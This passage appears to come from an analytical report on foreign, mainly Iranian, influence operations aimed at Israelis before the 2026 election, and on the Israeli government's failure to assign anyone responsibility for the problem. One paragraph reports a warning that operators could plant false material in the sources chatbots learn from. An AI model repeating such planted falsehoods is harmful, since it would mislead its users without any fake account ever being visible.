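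The AI content that investigators have described most clearly is meant to frighten people. In June 2025, researchers for Israel's Diaspora Ministry found bot networks, very probably directed by Iran, spreading AI-edited pictures of burning buildings and a crashed aircraft. The March 2026 Ynetnews article *Iran's propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel — in Hebrew* adds that operators can now produce images of destruction within seconds of a siren.

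### Networks aimed at Israelis before the 2026 election

All Israel News' *Watchdog warns foreign-run social media accounts seek to influence Israeli election* reports that FakeReporter warned of AI-powered "sleeper cells" that imitate real accounts to influence voters. The article's most concrete case, which does not depend on AI, is a Facebook fan group in the name of Naama Lazimi, a member of parliament, that had attracted thousands of Israelis. Lazimi became suspicious of the group, and an investigation concluded that an Iranian operator had created it. The method resembles those in the study, but the audience was several times larger than ADUK's on Telegram.

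Ynetnews describes the members of Isnad, a pro-Hamas network, as real users from Arab countries who pose as Israelis and are led by an Egyptian dissident in Turkey. They published more than 2,300 posts and comments on X in the first ten days of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and these drew over 660,000 impressions. That is fewer than 300 per post, but one post can matter more than hundreds of others if an influencer believes it is real. Yoav Eliassi, a right-wing influencer with hundreds of thousands of followers, believed that "Nira Levy", whose post incited the prime minister's assassination, was a real Israeli, and he shared the post to attack the government's opponents.

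Isnad also weakens the study's inference that sustained effort points to state involvement. If Isnad is the volunteer movement it appears to be, ideologically committed people can sustain a similar effort without state involvement.

In August 2026, *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn* (Ifrah, 2026) described a post on X by "Daniel Omer" that appeared to wish Netanyahu and his wife the fate of the Ceaușescus, the Romanian ruling couple executed in 1989. All of this reporting predates the October vote, so it cannot show whether any network affected the result.

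Siman-Tov and Fridman warn of a newer danger: operators could plant false material in the sources that chatbots learn from, and the chatbots would then repeat it to users. The two cite no Israeli case of this. If this happened, the study's list of signs would be of little help, because readers would never see a fake account.

### What the government did

The Comptroller confirms the study's diagnosis and shows that the Cyber Directorate had already made it in 2017, when it wrote that nobody saw themselves as responsible for the problem. The National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, held meetings about the problem in 2018 and 2022 but did not follow through. In 2023 Netanyahu gave the subject to the Intelligence Ministry, which planned a permanent monitoring center that would bring together experts, research institutes and civil society groups. The planned center was similar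 to the body that Orpaz and Siman-Tov proposed. The government closed the ministry in March 2024 and did not assign the subject to anyone else.

The head of the Cyber Directorate took the problem to Netanyahu that August. Netanyahu asked for a plan but warned that such work could look like an attempt to take over public debate. The directorate sent the plan to his military secretary in September. Ten months later, after the auditors asked about it, Netanyahu's chief of staff replied that it had never reached him. By then the council had left the subject to the directorate. In August 2025 the directorate, under a new head, said it would deal only with influence campaigns that grew out of cyberattacks. As of March 2026 Israel had no national policy on the matter and no agency in charge of it.

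The study's other proposals fared somewhat better. The Shin Bet had monitored foreign influence outside election periods since mid-2020. By July 2025 it had not begun preparing for the 2026 vote, but it reported in January 2026 that it had started. According to Shin Bet documents, a civil society group helped expose Twitter profiles that a foreign actor ran during the 2022 election. This supports the suspicion raised in the study that some of the election accounts it covered were foreign, but the Comptroller does not name the country.

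Proposals to regulate platforms stalled because ministers could not agree on legislation. Lessons on disinformation are optional in schools, and the main website for them had only about 9,000 visits in about 17 months. The Comptroller wants the subject made compulsory. A government program that teaches adults basic digital skills has had more than 190,000 participants, and its courses include material on false information.

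The National Security Council now favors a dedicated body under the Prime Minister's Office. Siman-Tov and Fridman support this, but argue that a new body will repeat the old failures unless officials first agree on what the threat is and who does what. The history only partly supports their argument, because officials broadly agreed on the severity of the threat as early as 2018 but lacked an agency with a budget and clear orders. Putting the body under the prime minister also raises a problem, because he would oversee judgments about which of his online critics are foreign.

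One security agency told the auditors in February 2025 that Israeli debate online was already so polarized that foreign operations could do relatively little damage, except during elections. The Comptroller also cites a 2023 paper on the 2016 American election, during which at least 32 million Twitter users may have seen Russian material. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing it and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Both are good reasons to be wary of the study's more intrusive proposals, such as supervising algorithms, but they are weaker objections to a small research body, which could find out whether the operations have any effect.

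The agreement between the audit and the study does not show that Orpaz influenced the audit. The Comptroller does not name her in the chapters on responsibility, monitoring, removal or education. A footnote cites a 2023 policy study by INSS and FakeReporter, commissioned by the Intelligence Ministry, whose Hebrew title is almost the same as that of the 2024 study. It could be an earlier version, but the footnote lists no authors. The ministry's plan for a monitoring center also followed a study it had commissioned. If that was the 2023 study, and if Orpaz helped write it, she had a part in the plan closest to her own proposal, but both are guesses. Siman-Tov and Fridman do not name the 2024 study, and neither do Ynetnews or All Israel News.
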